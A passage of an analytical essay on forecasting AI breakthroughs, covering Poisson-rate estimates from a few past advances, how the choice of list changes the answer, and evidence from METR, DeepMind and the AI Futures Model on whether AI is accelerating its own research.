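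More compute could also make new methods worthwhile. Forethought points out that if different methods become useful at different scales, those that need much larger training runs may be more or less valuable than the ones already found. In that case, the Transformer's multiple is a poor guide to the size of the next large advance, even if a forecaster is confident that one is coming.

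## What a handful of breakthroughs can tell a forecaster

Forecasters have very few past breakthroughs from which to estimate how soon the next one will come. The usual candidates are deep learning, the Transformer and reasoning models, and not everyone accepts all three. Standard statistical methods can estimate a rate from so few events, but the estimated chance of another breakthrough within ten years can be 18 percent or 74 percent, depending on which advances count and when the count begins.

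### Estimating a rate from one or two events

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, in which breakthroughs happen at random but at a constant average rate. If that rate is r per year, the chance that h years pass without a breakthrough is e^(−rh).

Nobody knows the rate r of AI breakthroughs, so the forecaster has to consider every possible value. A Bayesian estimate gives each rate a starting weight, called a prior, then multiplies it by the probability that the rate would have produced the actual record. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice when there is little other information, makes the starting weight proportional to 1/√r. The resulting estimate is the same whether the forecaster works in breakthroughs per year or years per breakthrough.

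A rate of r produces n events in T years with a probability proportional to r^n × e^(−rT). Multiplying by the prior gives each rate a new weight of r^(n−0.5) × e^(−rT). The average of e^(−rh) over these weights is (T/(T+h))^(n+0.5), which is the chance of no further event in the next h years. So

P(at least one within h years) = 1 − (T/(T+h))^(n+0.5)

The field of AI conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If deep learning is its only breakthrough, as Kai-Fu Lee held, n is 1 and T is 70 years. The chance of no further breakthrough in the next ten years is then (70/80)^1.5, or 0.82, so the chance of at least one is 18 percent. The 95 percent interval for the rate runs from about one breakthrough every 650 years to one every 15.

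Someone who accepts a lower threshold for a breakthrough could start at AlexNet in 2012 and count two more in 14 years, the Transformer and reasoning models. The chance of no further breakthrough within ten years is then (14/24)^2.5, or 0.26, so the chance of at least one is 74 percent. The interval for the rate is about 3 to 46 percent a year. Lindy's law, which uses only the time since the last event, gives about a 42 percent chance of another advance as big as AlexNet within ten years.

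The choice of prior affects the two answers much less than the count does. A flat prior, which gives every rate the same starting weight, yields 23 and 80 percent. A prior proportional to 1/r yields 12.5 and 66 percent.

### What goes on the list

The same formula can be applied to several reasonable lists, and one unreasonable one.

| Breakthroughs counted | Start of the count | Number and years | Chance of another within ten years | 95% interval for the yearly rate |
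|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning only | 1956 | 1 in 70 | 18% | 0.15–6.7% |
| Deep learning, the Transformer, reasoning models | 1956 | 3 in 70 | 37% | 1.2–11% |
| The same three | 1986, backpropagation paper | 3 in 40 | 54% | 2.1–20% |
| The Transformer and reasoning models | 2012, AlexNet | 2 in 14 | 74% | 3–46% |
| All three | 2012, AlexNet | 3 in 14 | 85% | 6–57% |

The last row is a mistake, because it counts the event that marks the start of the period. The others are all defensible, but they estimate different things. The 18 percent is the chance of something as important as deep learning, while the 74 percent also covers smaller advances that build on it. A forecaster who combines the rate from the fourth row with the size of advance from the first will expect advances like deep learning far too often.

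Counting reasoning models as a breakthrough makes a large difference by itself. Without them, the fourth row would have one breakthrough in 14 years and a chance of 55 percent. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared, which is a good reason to count them. But the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, so a forecaster interested in those tasks could reasonably leave reasoning models out.

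The three breakthroughs in the second row all came in the last 14 of the 70 years since 1956. If they had fallen at random over those 70 years, the chance of this would be (14/70)^3, or less than 1 percent. Either the rate of breakthroughs has risen a lot, or people compiling lists of them favor recent ones. Both explanations are plausible, and either would undermine an estimate that assumes a constant rate and an impartial list.

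### How the record misleads

People name breakthroughs in hindsight. Transformers took two or three years to start looking impressive, so an equally important method from 2025 might not be recognized yet. If recognition takes three years, the record since AlexNet covers only 11 years, and the 74 percent figure rises to 80 percent.

Hindsight can also create an apparent acceleration. A commenter in an online discussion of AI breakthroughs described a field whose discoveries come ever faster while each adds half as much knowledge as the one before. Suppose the first discovery takes 12 years and the next four take 6, 4, 3 and 2.4. If a discovery must be at least a sixteenth as large as the first to count as a breakthrough, all five qualify, and the field appears to be speeding up. Yet knowledge grows more slowly during each of the last three intervals than during the one before it. The sixth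 discovery falls below the threshold, so the breakthroughs seem to stop without warning. Lowering the threshold to include it would extend the trend for only a little longer.

In a true Poisson process, a forecaster can start counting from a success without distorting the estimate, provided that success is left out of the count. But choosing the success because of what followed it does distort the estimate. Forecasters start at 2012 because the years since have been so productive. The multilayer perceptron of 1967, also on Scott Alexander's list of landmarks, would be an equally good place to start, but nothing else on his list came in the next 14 years. From that record, a forecaster in 1981 would have used the formula to estimate a 24 percent chance of another landmark within the next ten years.

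The model also treats breakthroughs as independent. If they come in clusters instead, the average rate may not predict a particular decade well. Suppose AI has productive periods, with a breakthrough every five years on average, and slow ones, with a breakthrough every fifty, and the next decade is equally likely to be either. A constant rate equal to the average, 0.11 a year, would give a 67 percent chance of at least one breakthrough in that decade. The actual chance is only 52 percent, because most breakthroughs happen in productive decades, which often have more than one.

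Accounting for growth in research effort raises the estimated chance of another breakthrough. Suppose effort has grown by 10 percent a year since 1956. All 70 years of work then equal about 10.5 years at the present level. If breakthroughs depend on effort rather than time, deep learning was one success in 10.5 years of work at today's scale. Even if effort stopped growing now, the chance of another within ten years would be 63 percent instead of 18 percent. This assumes that a breakthrough takes as much work today as it did in the past. If the work needed has grown as fast as the effort, no correction is needed.

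### What one size reveals about the next

A single breakthrough provides some evidence about how often breakthroughs occur, but almost none about how large others will be. Their size is hardest to predict when rare, very large breakthroughs account for most of the total progress, because a short record will usually contain none of them.

AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose one theory is that every breakthrough is worth five years of progress, and a rival theory is that 19 out of 20 are worth five years and the other one is worth 500. Under the second theory, the average breakthrough is worth about 30 years, six times as much as under the first, and the rare large ones provide 84 percent of the total progress. But a five-year breakthrough is almost equally likely under both theories. Someone who considered them equally likely should raise the probability of the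 first to only 51 percent after seeing one five-year breakthrough, and to 56 percent after seeing five in a row. Reaching 90 percent would take 43 in a row.

Hanson's earthquake comparison applies the same reasoning to an unusually large event. In the technologies AI Impacts studied, very large jumps contributed significantly to total progress but didn't dominate it. Nobody has comparable figures for AI methods.

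If breakthrough sizes are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties, the next breakthrough is equally likely to take any place in the size ranking, whatever the distribution is. After three breakthroughs, the fourth has a one in four chance of being the largest and a one in four chance of being the smallest. A forecaster can calculate the probability of a new record from this alone, but not how far it will exceed the old one.

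### Whether AI has changed the rate

All these estimates use the past to predict the future, which is reasonable only if research still works roughly as it did. AI systems now do part of that research, and the best public evidence of their effect comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

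Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, and another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A slow baseline would make almost any later period look fast, which is the clock-start problem in reverse.

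Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model reported a much larger effect. They estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure from a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate for individuals, the company as a whole wouldn't become 12 times as productive, because people still have to wait for experiments to run.

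Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant overall speed-up in its own AI research, according to its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, described in the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to correct about 88 percent of the changes. An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing.

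The two findings conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind's index grew 1.3 times as fast as before, which is the low end of what METR considered plausible for Anthropic. With only about six months of data, a real speed-up of that size could easily fail a significance test. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the laboratory's faster progress to AI's help in developing new models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. His interview remark deserves less weight than the laboratory's own measurements, but it is more recent.

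In the Poisson model, doubling the arrival rate has the same effect as doubling the number of years in the forecast. The table applies the range from METR's assessment to the two original counts, assuming that the speed-up lasts ten years and raises the arrival rate of breakthroughs by the same factor.

| Speed-up | One breakthrough in 70 years | Two breakthroughs in 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 74% |
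| 1.3 times | 23% | 81% |
| 2 times | 31% | 89% |
| 3 times | 41% | 94% |

Even a threefold speed-up changes the answer less than the choice of list does. The assumption behind the table may also be wrong. METR measured overall improvement. That could have doubled because AI helps researchers make many small refinements, without changing how often they make breakthroughs like the Transformer.

AI might also have trouble because ideas tend to get harder to find. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for faster discovery in public records and found it clearly in software security. The OpenSSL project, for example, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities by early August 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. Discovery had probably sped up in mathematics too, but they found no clear acceleration in seven records of improvements to algorithms.

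Some of those records show gains shrinking sharply. The time needed to multiply two large n × n tables of numbers grows roughly as n raised to some power. Mathematicians lowered the best proven value of that power from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, but the six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. Gurobi, a program that solves scheduling and planning problems, became only 1.4 times as fast through four yearly releases from 2022 to 2025, whereas some programs of this type had earlier doubled in speed every year.

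But gains don't always shrink. The chess program Stockfish has improved steadily since 2013, by about 50 rating points a year. An open competition to train a small language model quickly has cut the time about 700-fold since 2019, and progress has been regular since September 2025. The five improvements AI contributed account for a fairly small share of the total. Cunningham and Rush also stress that companies may keep their best algorithms secret, so an acceleration could be missing from public records where it matters most.

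*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how automated research could have diminishing returns. AI agents might be the cheapest way to find the easier improvements, after which it becomes worth paying people to look for the rest. Progress would then speed up quickly when the agents arrived and slow down once they had found the improvements they could. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and a year is short compared with the gaps between past breakthroughs.

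### The AI Futures Model

Few published forecasts count breakthroughs explicitly. More often, forecasters extend a trend that earlier breakthroughs helped produce, and so assume that enough new ones will come to sustain it. Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, defended this practice in a 2025 conference talk summarized by AI Engineer. He argued that straight lines on logarithmic graphs are a good default because they have lasted through large changes in scale. He acknowledged that another advance like the Transformer could make the line steeper, and that slower growth in computing could flatten it.

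AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends METR's time-horizon trend to the point where AI could do all of a leading AI project's coding. It then adjusts for slower growth in computing and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Its developers used Lindy's law to decide how far to trust the trend, and were willing to extend it for a few years but not confidently for thirty.

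The model has no separate term for a new paradigm. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether it should include one, as a yearly chance that the slope changes. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 380-fold in five years. If a new method halved the doubling time at the start of those five years, the horizon would grow about 145,000-fold. If breakthroughs continue at the past rate of two in 14 years, the chance of none in five years is 47 percent. A forecaster using that rate would give almost even odds to 380-fold growth and spread the remaining probability over outcomes up to 145,000-fold.

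The developers also corrected an error in their earlier *AI 2027* forecast, which had implicitly assumed that software research never gets harder. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software kept improving twice as fast forever. That correction, together with a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, delayed the forecast date by about two years. Other changes brought the total delay to between three and five years. Eli Lifland's median for automated coding was the middle of 2032, with a 10 percent chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2085. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, puts 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032. Kwa based it on the AI Futures Model, so the similar date adds little confidence.

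It is too early to judge those dates, but one shorter-term expectation looks wrong so far. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought the time-horizon trend had probably steepened because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and that it would more likely than not slow within a year or two. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report suggested a faster trend since 2024 based on only six data points, and a later update confirmed it. The trend hadn't slowed by November 2026, though the two years Kokotajlo allowed don't end until late 2027.

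Other forecasters also expected too little. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast that AI would speed up progress in 2026 by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz places METR's finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. These forecasters had corrected for ideas getting harder to find and for bottlenecks in research. Those corrections made their forecasts for the first year too low, but may still prove right over a decade.

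### Forecasts that depend on one more breakthrough

In 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth thought deep learning was about one Transformer-sized advance away from human-level AGI. He reasoned that another improvement as large as the one from pre-Transformer models to those of 2022 would produce models at least as capable as people.

Wentworth extrapolated the timing of the next breakthrough from two gaps. He had expected the deep learning boom to fade like earlier ones, with a new paradigm after 10 to 15 years, but the Transformer came after about five. Another five years had passed by 2022, so the next advance seemed slightly overdue. He put the chance of AGI within about five years at 20 to 30 percent, partly because he expected the next step to be harder and regarded the Transformer's quick arrival as a single data point. If another year or two passed without a breakthrough,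 he would expect a much longer wait.

Reasoning models appeared about two years later. If they count as the kind of advance Wentworth predicted, he was roughly right about its arrival. His claim that one such advance would be enough looks weaker, since none of the six models Epoch AI tested on its own work in November 2026 met its standard for employees. But he had allowed two or three years for a new method's abilities to become clear, and his five-year period isn't over.

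If reasoning models don't count as a breakthrough, his own rule required him to lengthen his forecast in 2024, just before AI began to improve much faster. In that case the forecast was wrong in a more basic way, because large gains came without the kind of breakthrough he was waiting for. Whether he was right therefore depends on a threshold that he described only by comparison with the Transformer, whose own gain has been estimated at anywhere from about 3 to 77.

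In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (March 2025), Ege Erdil tried not to rely on either trends or counts of breakthroughs. He pointed out that a 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do mentioned neither programming nor mathematics. Someone who extended the trends of that time would have missed the abilities that mattered most nine years later. He expected many more sudden gains of this kind.

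His alternative starts from the brain. Evolution produced its learning method with at most about 10^45 operations of search. People had already used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 operations in developing AI, and he expected that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, the chance that it falls within the next three is 3/15, or 20 percent. Starting from 10^26 makes the chance 3/19, or 16 percent. He halved the result to 10 percent because the model might be wrong, then argued that the real chance was higher, since developers can make up for a worse method with more computing.

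This calculation doesn't use a list of past breakthroughs, but it assumes an even spread over powers of ten, which plays the same role as the prior in the Poisson estimate. There is little evidence for this assumption beyond the two endpoints. Erdil's expectation of sudden gains has had mixed results. AI has acquired new abilities since March 2025, but the overall Epoch index has risen without another step as large as the one from o1-mini to o1.

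### Estimating arrival, size and delay separately

The record does show that the arrival rate hasn't been zero. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl similarly inferred from reasoning models, whose gains came largely without bigger training runs, that researchers probably hadn't found all the useful techniques yet. That is a fair inference about whether more will come, but the Poisson formula can't independently confirm it. Its prior already assumes a rate above zero, and no number of past breakthroughs can rule out that researchers have just found the last one.

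A forecaster can do better by separately estimating when a breakthrough will arrive, how large it will be and how long it will take to have much effect. If the next advance needs five years to have much effect, as the Transformer did, it has to arrive within five years to matter within ten. Based on a count of two breakthroughs in 14 years, this delay lowers the chance of an advance that matters within ten years from 74 percent to 53 percent. If the delay were only one year, because the data centers already exist, the chance would be 71 percent. Based on a count of one breakthrough in 70 years, a five-year delay lowers the chance from 18 percent to 10 percent.

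The ranking argument gives a one in four chance that the next advance will be larger than each of the previous three. Combining this with the 53 percent chance that it arrives in time gives about a 13 percent chance of both. Each part of that figure rests on an assumption that can be disputed separately. A skeptic might accept the arrival rate but argue that later advances tend to be smaller, while an optimist might expect AI researchers to shorten the delay.

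Three breakthroughs are too few to predict the year of the next one, since even the more generous count is consistent with rates from 3 to 46 percent a year. They also don't support a standard multiple for performance gains, because the measured gains are unequal. Even if the gains had been similar, so few of them couldn't rule out a much larger one in the future.
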